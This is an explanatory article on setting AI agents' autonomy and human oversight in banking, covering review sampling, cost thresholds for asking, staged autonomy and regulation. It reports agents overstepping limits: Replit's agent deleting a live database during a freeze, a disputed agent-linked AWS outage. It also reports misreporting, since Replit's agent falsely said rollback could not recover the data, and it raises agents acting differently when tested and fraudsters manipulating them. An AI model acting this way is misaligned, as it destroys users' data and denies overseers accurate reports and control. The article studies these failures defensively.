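Reviewing only a sample of an agent's work can make careful review practical. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. According to The Tribune, McKinsey's report on financial crime lists checking samples instead of every output as one of several measures that could together cut costs by more than half. McKinsey also warns that in regulated work, switching to samples is a decision about compliance and risk as well. It argues for sampling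 mainly on cost, and neither text measures how many errors sampling catches.

If 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the bank checks 300 at random, it has a 95% chance of including at least one bad refund. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the chance of finding any at the 1% error rate would drop to about 34%. The bank would therefore have to spend some of the time it saved on reading each sampled case properly.

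The bank can review a sample of finished cases, notice that the agent keeps misreading cancellation emails, and correct it. But reviewers usually find a wrong refund after the money has gone, and nobody checks the refunds outside the sample. That may be acceptable for a $38 parking charge, but somebody would still have to read the case before the bank made a payment it couldn't afford to lose.

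## Why should a prototype and a production system be set differently?

The same mistake by the same model can cost a bank nothing in a test database and a great deal in the ledger that records customers' balances. The bank can use the size of the likely loss to decide whether an agent should act at once, ask first or leave the action alone. The answer often differs between a prototype, which people build to find out whether an idea works, and production, the live system that customers depend on.

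### Weighing an error against an interruption

The method goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), in which Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, describes LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

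Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value and weights the values by their probabilities. An unwanted appointment is usually worse than an unwanted question, but if the user does want the appointment, asking is worse than just making it. This produces two thresholds for how likely the user is to want the appointment. LookOut should do nothing below the lower one, act above the upper one, and ask in between. The thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted appointment does more harm, so LookOut should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so LookOut can act when it is less sure.

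The same reasoning works for an agent that wants to change a record or make a payment. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if it is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of asking, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay.
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.

The chance that the person approving an action is wrong is an addition to Horvitz's scheme. LookOut asked the user about her own wishes, which she would normally know, but a clerk who approves a change to a ledger can be mistaken.

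If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost of errors is *pL*. If it asks, the bank pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. Asking is cheaper when

*c* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*, which simplifies to *rpL* > *c*.

The agent should ask for a review when the loss the reviewer is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review.

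The bank can also block the action, which avoids both costs but gives up the action's benefit, *b*. Blocking is best when acting and asking would each cost more than *b*. If asking costs less than acting, blocking is best when *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL* exceeds *b*.

Horvitz points out that designers can also choose thresholds directly, and that doing so implies a calculation of this kind even if nobody has done it. The bank's $50 limit on refunds is an example. Suppose a clerk's review costs $1 (two minutes at $30 an hour) and catches 90% of wrong refunds, and the bank loses the full amount of any it misses. A $50 limit is then right if about 2.2% of the agent's refunds are wrong. The limit could rise to about $220 if only 0.5% were wrong, and should fall to about $11 if 10% were wrong.

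### A scratch database and a live ledger

Suppose an agent is about to change a scratch database, which a programmer has filled with invented records and can rebuild in minutes, and then make a similar change to the bank's live ledger. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. The last column shows the same ledger with a much less attentive reviewer.

| | Scratch database | Live ledger, attentive reviewer | Live ledger, inattentive reviewer |
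|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loss, *L* | $50 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of asking, *c* | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Catch rate, *r* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.136 |
| Expected cost if the agent acts | $0.50 | $200 | $200 |
| Expected cost if it asks | $2.05 | $22 | About $175 |
| Benefit, *b* | Above $0.50 | $100 | $100 |
| Best choice | Act | Ask | Block |

For the scratch database, a review costs $2 and would prevent an expected loss of $0.45, so asking for one wastes money. The agent should ask for a review when it works on the ledger, even though it is ten times less likely to make an error there, because the loss from an error would be 4,000 times larger.

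The catch rate of 0.136 is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. With that reviewer, asking is still better than acting, because it costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of about $27. But the remaining risk is larger than the $100 benefit, so the agent shouldn't make the change at all. The reviewer would have to catch at least 51% of errors for asking to be better than not making the change. At the 59.6% that participants managed in Yan's experiment, the review and the remaining risk would together cost about $83, only about $17 less than the benefit.

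### Where the calculation can mislead

The calculation assumes that the reviewer never refuses a correct action. If the attentive reviewer wrongly refused 5% of correct changes, the bank would lose about another $5 of benefit per request, and asking would cost about $27 instead of $22. That wouldn't change the decision here, but it could where the benefit is small.

The formula also treats the catch rate, *r*, as fixed, however often the agent asks. If attention fades with repeated questions, as it did among Anthropic's testers, each needless question about a scratch database lowers *r* for questions about the ledger, and *c* does not include that effect.

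The chance of error is probably the hardest figure to estimate. If the agent were wrong on one in 200 ledger changes instead of one in 1,000, asking even the attentive reviewer would cost $102, and the bank should block the change. A small trial could easily miss that difference.

Expected cost is an average, so it suits losses that are independent and small enough for the bank to absorb. It is a poor guide to errors that could ruin the bank, even unlikely ones, so a hard limit makes more sense there than a finely judged threshold. Blocking a change can still lead to errors, because somebody may make it by hand instead.

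### What changes when customers arrive

**Real customers and money** make the largest difference to *L*. In a prototype of the card-dispute agent, the cardholders are invented, and a wrong refund changes a number in a test table. In production, a mistake may leave a cardholder without money she needs for rent, and the bank may have to compensate her as well as correct the balance.

**Reversibility** also affects the loss. A programmer can rebuild the scratch database by running a script. The bank can restore last night's copy of the ledger, but that would also erase the genuine payments customers have made since, and somebody would have to re-enter them. Restoring a backup cannot undo a letter the cardholder has already read.

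An error in a shared system can spread to the systems that depend on it. A bank's ledger supplies figures to statements, fraud checks and management reports, so a wrong entry may reach all of them before anyone notices. Engineers call the extent of such damage the blast radius. An error in a prototype that nothing else depends on affects only the prototype.

Legal duties apply once the agent handles real people's accounts. The bank may have to correct errors by a deadline, protect personal data, keep records and explain its decisions. A mistake that is easy to repair can still have serious consequences if it breaks one of these duties.

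**Attackers** can raise *p*. Nobody gains by deceiving a prototype that reads invented letters. The live agent reads letters from anyone who disputes a charge, and a fraudster can try fifty wordings until one produces a refund. The error rate the bank measured on ordinary cases may then be far too low, because the attacker will look for cases where the agent fails.

At a higher **volume**, the same error rate produces more mistakes. An agent that handles 20 test cases a week with an error rate of 0.1% will probably run for most of a year before it makes a mistake. At 1,000 refunds a day, it makes about one mistake a day. Errors can also come in runs. If a faulty update made the agent pay every refund twice, and the average refund were $45, the bank would lose $45,000 a day until somebody stopped it.

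### Freedom in the prototype, and what gets left behind

A well-isolated prototype is a good place for high autonomy because errors there do little harm and the team needs to see them. If a programmer approves each step, she may correct a bad plan before the agent acts on it, and never learn that the agent would have searched for another credential at step 12. Letting the agent run also spares her dozens of trivial prompts that would get her into the habit of clicking "allow".

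The argument depends on the prototype being truly isolated. It should have invented data, credentials that work only on test systems, and no way to send messages or money outside. It should also be easy to destroy and rebuild. A team that copies last month's disputes into its prototype to have realistic cases gives an unsupervised agent access to real cardholders' records. Connecting an email tool to the ordinary mail server also breaks the isolation, because a test letter sent to a real address will be delivered.

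A safe prototype becomes dangerous if it goes into production with the same settings. This can happen without anyone deciding it should. Suppose a programmer gives the agent her own broad credential because requesting a narrow one takes a week. She also adds a rule allowing all database commands and tells the model that nobody is available to answer questions. The demonstration goes well, a manager asks for a pilot with real cases, and somebody replaces the test database's address with the ledger's, leaving the other settings unchanged.

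That last edit may be a single line of configuration. The agent still acts without asking, which was the right setting for the scratch database. But if its error rate is still 1%, each unapproved change now has an expected cost of $2,000 instead of $0.50.

In the report of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want an agent's permissions to fit its current task. They also want any increase in access to be explicitly authorised, not inherited from broader permissions assigned earlier. For the disputes agent, the bank could follow this by writing the production settings from scratch, issuing new credentials, and making the prototype's credentials expire on a fixed date. Copying the prototype's settings and removing the dangerous ones would be quicker, but somebody would have to recognise every dangerous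 one.

### Replit's agent and a live database

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it in what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that it did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

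When Lemkin questioned the agent, it apologised and said it had panicked at empty query results. These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier state, could not recover the data. LatestLY reproduces his later post reporting that the rollback had worked. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than it first seemed, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

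Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation of the cause.

Before Replit introduced separate databases, its apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to an extract from Replit's announcement carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur. An agent doing ordinary development work was therefore working on live records, and Lemkin's freeze seems to have depended on the model following an instruction.

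Replit now gives each published app its own production database, which the agent cannot modify directly and can read only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, including by deleting columns and tables, and Replit applies those changes to the production database when a user publishes a new version. An agent could therefore still cause the loss of live data, but only after a person publishes the change. Replit recommends testing such changes on a temporary copy of the production environment.

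Two months after the incident, Replit introduced four autonomy levels, according to its *September 19, 2025* release notes. They range from Low, at which the agent only works through a task list, to Max, at which it plans completely by itself. A user who picks too high a level may get a badly planned app, but the database separation still keeps the agent from writing to live records.

### An AWS outage with a disputed cause

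In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh's summary for Reuters, the newspaper claimed that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. One of the unnamed people, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

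Amazon published a reply rejecting this account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI tools were involved only by coincidence.

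The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the argument over blame. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that engineers used Kiro, and doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An agent can delete a live environment without asking only if it has both the access and the autonomy. Amazon names access as the cause, while the newspaper's sources emphasise autonomy. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but neither account provides evidence on whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment.

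Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which can catch a bad change from either a person or an agent. In March 2026, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried another Financial Times report, this one on Amazon's retail business. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius and listed AI-assisted changes among several factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. A senior engineer's time costs more than a junior colleague's, so requiring senior sign-off raises *c* in the hope of raising *r*.

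These incidents don't show how often agents damage live systems, because nobody has published how many times agents made similar changes safely. But in both cases, the company said an agent or its user could reach more of the live system than intended, and it responded by restricting access to production.

### Earning autonomy in stages

When the disputes agent is new, the bank can only guess at its error rate on real cases. It can find out more safely by giving the agent authority in stages:

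1. **Run without effect.** The agent works on real cases alongside the clerks, but its refund tool only records what it would have paid. The bank compares these records with the clerks' decisions. A second person looks at the disagreements, since the clerk may be the one who is wrong.
2. **Approve everything.** The agent can now request real refunds, and a clerk has to allow each one. The bank re-examines some of the approved refunds to check that the clerk is still catching errors.
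3. **Review a sample.** The agent makes small refunds of one simple kind, such as duplicate charges, without approval. The harness holds each payment for a day, and a clerk checks a random sample before the money leaves.
4. **Act within limits.** The agent handles more kinds of dispute and pays up to $50 at once, with a cap on the total it can pay in a day. Everything else goes to a clerk. Sampling continues at a lower rate.

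In the first stage, the agent's actions have no effect, so the bank can't see what would have followed from them, such as a cardholder's angry reply to a badly worded letter. It also can't see whether the agent would have mishandled that reply.

Bengio and colleagues also want organisations to relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The deploying organisation should decide beforehand what would justify expanding or restricting that autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar progression, with each step up decided by demonstrated reliability. Agents start by only making recommendations, then share the work with people, then do limited tasks under review, and finally act more freely within set policies.

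The calculation can supply one condition for giving the disputes agent more autonomy. With the costs used earlier, letting the agent issue $50 refunds without approval is worthwhile if no more than about 2.2% are wrong. The number of cases the bank needs to establish this depends on how rare the errors are. The bank might also require that no refund has got past a limit that should have stopped it, and that staff have cancelled a batch of held payments in a drill. A named manager would then approve the change.

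Reducing an agent's autonomy should be easier than increasing it. Bengio and colleagues describe guidance from AWS under which systems start with mandatory human oversight and automatically reduce their own autonomy when they detect a security event. The harness could go back to requiring human approval for every action the disputes agent takes if daily refunds suddenly doubled or somebody found a successful prompt injection. A manager could then review the evidence.

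The bank should also reduce the agent's autonomy when it switches to a new model, because the good record belongs to the old one. A newer version can be worse at staying within its authorised scope, as was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved for that reason. The bank should do the same if it adds a tool or lets the agent remember earlier cases. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the organisation approved it.

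A good record can also mislead. Ten thousand correct refunds of duplicate charges are little evidence of how the agent would handle a disputed hotel bill, so the bank should extend authority only to the kinds of case it has checked. Fraudsters may not target the agent until it can pay without approval, so it may then perform worse than it did under supervision. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise for safety evaluations generally. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a reviewer, its supervised record is a poor guide to how it will act unsupervised.

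Reducing the agent's authority can also be difficult in practice, because once it handles 1,000 refunds a day, the bank may have moved its clerks to other work. Returning to careful approval of every refund would take about four of them full time. Without them, a manager would be tempted to leave the agent running or let the remaining staff approve requests unread. The bank could avoid this by planning for the agent to slow down when it loses authority and for less urgent refunds to wait in a queue.

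Staged release is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly argument and agreement among practitioners. Bengio and colleagues compile principles and companies' practices, and Cheng and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an email agent that they don't present as a real deployment. Neither group compares organisations that released agents in stages with those that didn't.

### How users respond to selective asking

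Users may also find it easier to accept an agent that acts alone on routine matters and asks about risky ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 450 people in the United States in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. Each participant supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want certain people to know. An agent then joined an online group discussion on their behalf, with either simulated colleagues or simulated relatives.

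The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the agent drafted each message and the participant had to approve or edit it. With full autonomy, the agent sent every message and the participant could only watch. With risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent most messages but held back any that a separate model had flagged as possibly revealing sensitive information, and asked the participant about them. The researchers also varied how much of the personal information the agent could use.

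Participants with the risk-contingent agent reported lower privacy concern (by 0.79 points on the study's scale) and higher trust (by 0.49 points) than those who approved every message. Full autonomy had no significant effect on either. Giving an agent access to all of a participant's information raised concern and lowered trust, but less so with the risk-contingent agent.

Zhang and colleagues found that the risk-contingent group reported feeling more in control than people who approved everything, and was also better at identifying privacy leaks in what the agent wrote. The warning about sensitive information looked the same at all three levels, so its design can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that people who approve every message pay less attention to the few that matter, so asking less often may have raised the catch rate used in the calculation.

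The experiment is only indirect evidence for a bank. Participants spent 12 to 15 minutes on the study, and the agent sent chat messages, not payments. The results also depend on a detector that chooses which messages to hold, and users might trust the agent even when the detector misses something. A cardholder could likewise feel reassured to hear that the disputes agent "asks a person about anything risky", but this would be justified only if the bank had checked how many risky refunds the agent pays without asking.

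## What do financial regulators expect of a bank that uses agents?

Financial regulators mostly let a bank decide how much an agent may do alone, and hold the bank responsible for the result. Their texts differ in legal force. A court or regulator can penalise a bank for breaching binding law. Supervisory guidance explains how the authority that inspects a bank thinks the bank should manage a risk. US supervisors say their guidance doesn't have the force of law, but an examiner can still criticise a bank for managing a risk badly. A voluntary framework creates no duties, although supervisors may borrow from it.

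### Laws that already apply

Much of the law that governs the card-dispute agent does not mention AI. In the United States, Regulation E generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate an error that a customer reports on a debit card. If the bank provisionally credits the account in the meantime, it can take up to 90 days for a card purchase and 45 days for most other errors. The deadlines are the same whether a clerk or an agent handles the case. A bank that required approval for every refund and let the requests pile up could miss these deadlines and breach the regulation.

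In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

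The bank's settings leave a gap here because they control money going out, and a refusal moves no money. Under the approval and threshold settings, the agent could reject a $5,000 claim and close the case without asking anyone. Refusing a $38 refund may be too minor for Article 22 to apply, but it might apply if the agent refuses $5,000 to someone who needs the money for rent. The bank would need a separate rule for escalating refusals.

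A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a clerk is involved. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By similar reasoning, a refusal might count as automated if the clerk approves whatever the agent recommends.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

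Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A lender could therefore give an agent any of several levels of autonomy and still comply, provided that the person overseeing it could intervene in practice.

In banking, the main high-risk use is assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, including by giving them a credit score. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The card-dispute agent seems to fall outside the high-risk list, but it could be covered if the bank also let it decide how much a cardholder may borrow. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for such high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a lending agent is still subject to human review in the meantime.

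The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compared the AI Act with existing banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. An EU bank therefore has to fit the Act's duties into the risk controls it already runs.

### What national supervisors add

US bank supervisors have long issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. In the April 2026 revision, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, they reportedly exclude agentic AI but expect banks to govern it themselves. A bank should check the exact wording before relying on the exclusion. Even if the exclusion is as broad as it sounds, the bank would still have to operate safely and meet deadlines like those in Regulation E.

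FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, is more specific about agents. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can easily trace what they did. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to restrict and track what agents do. The report creates no new duties and is addressed to brokerage firms, not banks.

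In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing duties instead of writing special rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under a separate regime, named senior managers answer for particular parts of the business. If the disputes agent wrongly rejected hundreds of claims, the responsible manager would have to show that she took reasonable steps to prevent it. The Bank of England also has model-risk principles for banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital.

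The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that explicitly include agents. MAS would expect an institution to judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Reliance is close to autonomy, because a bank relies more on an agent that pays refunds than on one that drafts letters. Another Singaporean authority, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries in January 2026. IMDA advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need human approval, and keep checking that the approval works.

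| Text | Who it covers | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations handling personal data under EU law | Binding law | Applies since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI in the EU | Binding law | Applies to credit assessment from December 2027 |
| SR 26-2 | US banks | Supervisory guidance | April 2026 |
| FINRA oversight report | US brokerage firms | Guidance without new duties | December 2025 |
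| FCA Consumer Duty | UK firms serving retail customers | Binding rules | In force since July 2023 |
| Bank of England model-risk principles | UK banks with approved capital models | Supervisory guidance | In effect since May 2024 |
| MAS guidelines | Singapore financial institutions | Supervisory guidance | Proposed November 2025 |
| IMDA framework | Organisations using agents | Voluntary | First published January 2026 |

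### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. Neither version is binding. The draft called its 12 practices a "menu" and said that following them doesn't excuse a bank from local law, but it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them.

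Four practices apply to the whole organisation, and eight apply to individual uses of AI from design onwards. A large bank using AI in a critical function may need robust versions of all twelve, while a small bank with a low-risk tool may need only some.

The draft gives several reasons why agents are harder to control than other AI. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and some errors may appear only in live use. It may take unauthorised actions that nobody can reverse. If it malfunctions, it can disrupt the databases and other systems it is connected to. Several agents may interact in unplanned ways, even without colluding. As a bank uses more agents, it becomes impractical for people to watch every decision in real time.

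Under the first practice, the board and senior managers decide how much of this risk the bank will accept. They consider how autonomous each use is and how it could affect customers, and they can prohibit some uses. The draft gives the example of prohibiting fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. At the disputes bank, the board might forbid agents from changing the main ledger without approval and let a manager set the refund limit within a range.

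The draft also calls for the people who check a system to be independent of those who build it. Staff who monitor a use of AI after its release should not have helped design or develop it. This matters when the bank considers giving the disputes agent more authority, because the team that built the agent has an interest in concluding that it is ready.

A bank has less control over an agent it buys than over one it builds. The draft warns that a supplier may replace the underlying model without adequate notice. The bank can't reduce the agent's autonomy in response to a change it doesn't know about, so it would have to require notice in the contract. Under the draft, a buyer should also examine how far the supplier designed the product for effective oversight. A refund tool that shows the clerk only an amount and a case number would be poorly designed for oversight.

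### When oversight counts as oversight

The draft lists "human involvement ensures effective oversight" as a misconception. Anthropic's tester study supports the draft's position, since people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

Bank managers can influence all of these. For example, the draft suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions, which would counter the pressure on clerks to close cases quickly.

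The draft describes several forms of oversight, which a bank can combine:

| Form | What people do | In the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | A clerk allows or refuses each refund |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors the system | A second model alerts a clerk to unusual refunds |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A clerk handles cases where the agent's confidence is low |
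| Human-in-command | Decide the extent of autonomy and set limits | A manager sets the refund limit and the daily cap |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or reduce what it does | The bank revokes the payment credential or returns to full approval |
| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when a customer appeals | A clerk reopens a refused claim |

Contestability is the only form in the table that the customer initiates. It could catch wrongful refusals that the other forms miss, because the cardholder knows she didn't make the payment. But she has to learn she can appeal, and some people will give up after the first refusal, so the bank would still need to check refused claims that nobody contested.

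To deal with the problem of scale, the draft proposes AI-in-the-loop, which means using AI to monitor AI. The draft expects such monitoring to become warranted as agents multiply, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The article also describes a toolkit that IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, completed on 25 May 2026. Some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which the toolkit calls "AI as a judge".

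An automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code can allow an action without a person seeing it. This goes beyond the oversight described in the draft, where humans remain in control and respond to the AI's alerts. Under the draft, machines may do most of the active monitoring, but the institution and its staff stay accountable. A bank could reasonably use a second model to screen refunds, but that model couldn't replace the human intervention that a customer is entitled to under the GDPR.

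### Controls on agents that move money

The draft adds controls for agents. A bank can give each agent its own documented identity, so staff can tell which agent did what. It can define actions the agent must never take and others that need human approval. It can give the agent only the access its task requires, and restrict its contact with other systems until there is good reason to trust it. Staff also watch for an agent that queries more databases or customer records than the job needs, which can be an early sign that it is exceeding its authorised scope.

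The draft gives payments particular attention. It mentions approval by one or two people for transactions above "a certain value", keeping agents away from payment systems so that a person has to execute each transaction, and keeping an audit trail of what agents do. These options cover all three of the bank's settings. The draft-only setting keeps the agent away from the payment system, the approval setting requires approval for every payment (a limit of zero), and the threshold setting has a limit of $50. The draft doesn't rank the options or suggest what the limit should be.

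It does ask banks to look for approval patterns that suggest a person is rubber-stamping requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, so the bank would also have to find out how many of the requests the clerk should have refused.

Performance can also change how much oversight an agent gets. The draft says banks should preferably set acceptable thresholds before they see the results, though it notes that this can be harder for agents. For some agents, staff have to assess particular actions as well as the final output. For example, a disputes agent might reach the right refund after opening ten unrelated customers' files, which a test of the refund alone would miss. If results are poor, the bank can increase human oversight or confine the system to lower-risk work until the problem is fixed.

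### What changed in October

The final October text keeps the 12 practices and their voluntary status, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk. The details above come from the June draft, so a bank should take the exact wording of any control from the October text.

A Reuters report carried by CNA describes the main changes for agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and the FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. A careful bank could have inferred most of this from the draft, which had suggested approval at "appropriate checkpoints", but the new wording makes it harder for a bank to treat its choice of triggers as a technical detail.

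The $50 limit is clear, but whether it is risk-based depends on how the bank chose it and what it leaves out. The limit does not account for contradictory evidence, or for whether the agent has already paid the same cardholder three times that week. A $45 refund in either situation may be riskier than a $60 refund of an obvious duplicate charge. The bank could add triggers for both situations, as long as the harness can test for them without relying on the agent's judgement.

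The FSB also dropped a comparison between agents and employees. The June draft had suggested that, as agents spread, institutions adapt their human resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some practical appeal, because an employee has a manager, a defined job and access that ends when she leaves, and an agent should have equivalents of all three. ExxonMobil's researchers used a similar comparison when they separated what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do.

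But the comparison can encourage a bank to trust an agent for the wrong reasons. A manager who tells a new clerk to "clear the backlog by Friday" can expect her to know that this doesn't mean refunding everyone. An agent might take the instruction literally and do so. The final text, as Reuters quotes it, warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

An agent can also change more abruptly than an employee. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a passage in the final report warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A clerk with a good ten-year record is unlikely to behave differently because someone edited a paragraph of her job description, but a similar edit to an agent's prompt could change its behavior, and the bank would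 then need to review the agent's authority again.

### Responses to the consultation

Banks, insurers, trade associations and AI groups responded to the consultation. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the consultation in a letter of 21 July and said it appreciated the FSB's leadership.

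The FSB's practices are voluntary, but guidance can become a de facto requirement when examiners use it as a checklist. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicted that the draft practices would probably influence supervisors, and advised institutions to compare their own controls with them. If enough supervisors and banks compare controls with the practices, examiners might expect a small bank to adopt an approach that worked in a case study of one large bank, even though the small bank has different customers and systems.

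Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the practices comprehensive and clearly written, but complained of a gap in "enforceability and specificity". The draft's wording helps explain the complaint, because it says that financial institutions "define" responsibilities and "implement" oversight. This makes it hard to tell whether a sentence describes what good banks do or sets a minimum for all banks.

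The practices could turn out too rigid or too weak, but these risks vary by control. A single refund limit for all banks would make little sense, because their error rates, losses and review costs differ so much. A requirement that someone can stop an agent's payments would be easier to apply everywhere. Regulators could require such a control and let each bank design it.

JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that its own controls broadly align with the draft. The bank traces each agent's actions, gives it a defined identity and minimal access, sets escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions, and has circuit breakers that can halt it. It also assigns responsibility to named people. At least one very large bank therefore considers the FSB's approach workable, but its response isn't evidence that the controls prevent losses, and a smaller bank may not have the staff to run all of them.

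### What the bank still has to decide

The AI Act, the FSB draft and IMDA's framework all call for stronger oversight as risk rises, and all three address the risk that people trust automation too much. None of them specifies a refund limit for the disputes bank, an acceptable error rate or how many minutes a clerk should spend on each case.

The bank has to be able to explain how it uses this freedom. If an examiner asks why the agent can pay $50 without approval, "our supplier's default" is a poor answer. The bank could instead show how it calculated the limit from its measured error rate, review cost and catch rate. It should also be able to name the manager who accepted the remaining losses. Refusals would need a separate calculation that includes the harm to the cardholder, since a wrongly rejected claim can look like a saving in the bank's accounts.

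## How can a bank set an agent's authority task by task?

Banks have long given their staff limited authority over money. A new clerk may refund only small sums, and a colleague has to approve any large payment she enters. A bank can apply most of these controls to an agent, but some work only because people make different mistakes from one another and have something to lose.

### Controls borrowed from staff

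The simplest control is a limit by role and amount. Axiomatics, which sells access-control software, gives sample rules for purchase orders. A procurement manager can approve an order only if it comes from her own department and falls within her spending limit. A payments clerk can pay only low-risk suppliers. The software refuses any approval or payment that no rule permits. Rules like these apply to agents almost unchanged, because the software checks a request the same way whether a person or a model made it.

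Separation of duties divides a payment between people so that nobody can complete it alone. Under the Axiomatics rules, whoever creates an order can't approve it, even if she is the vice-president of finance. A second person can then catch mistakes, and a thief needs an accomplice. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that applies the same idea to agents, so that no one should be able to request, approve and execute the same movement of money. An agent that can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment could pay a fraudster without exceeding its permissions.

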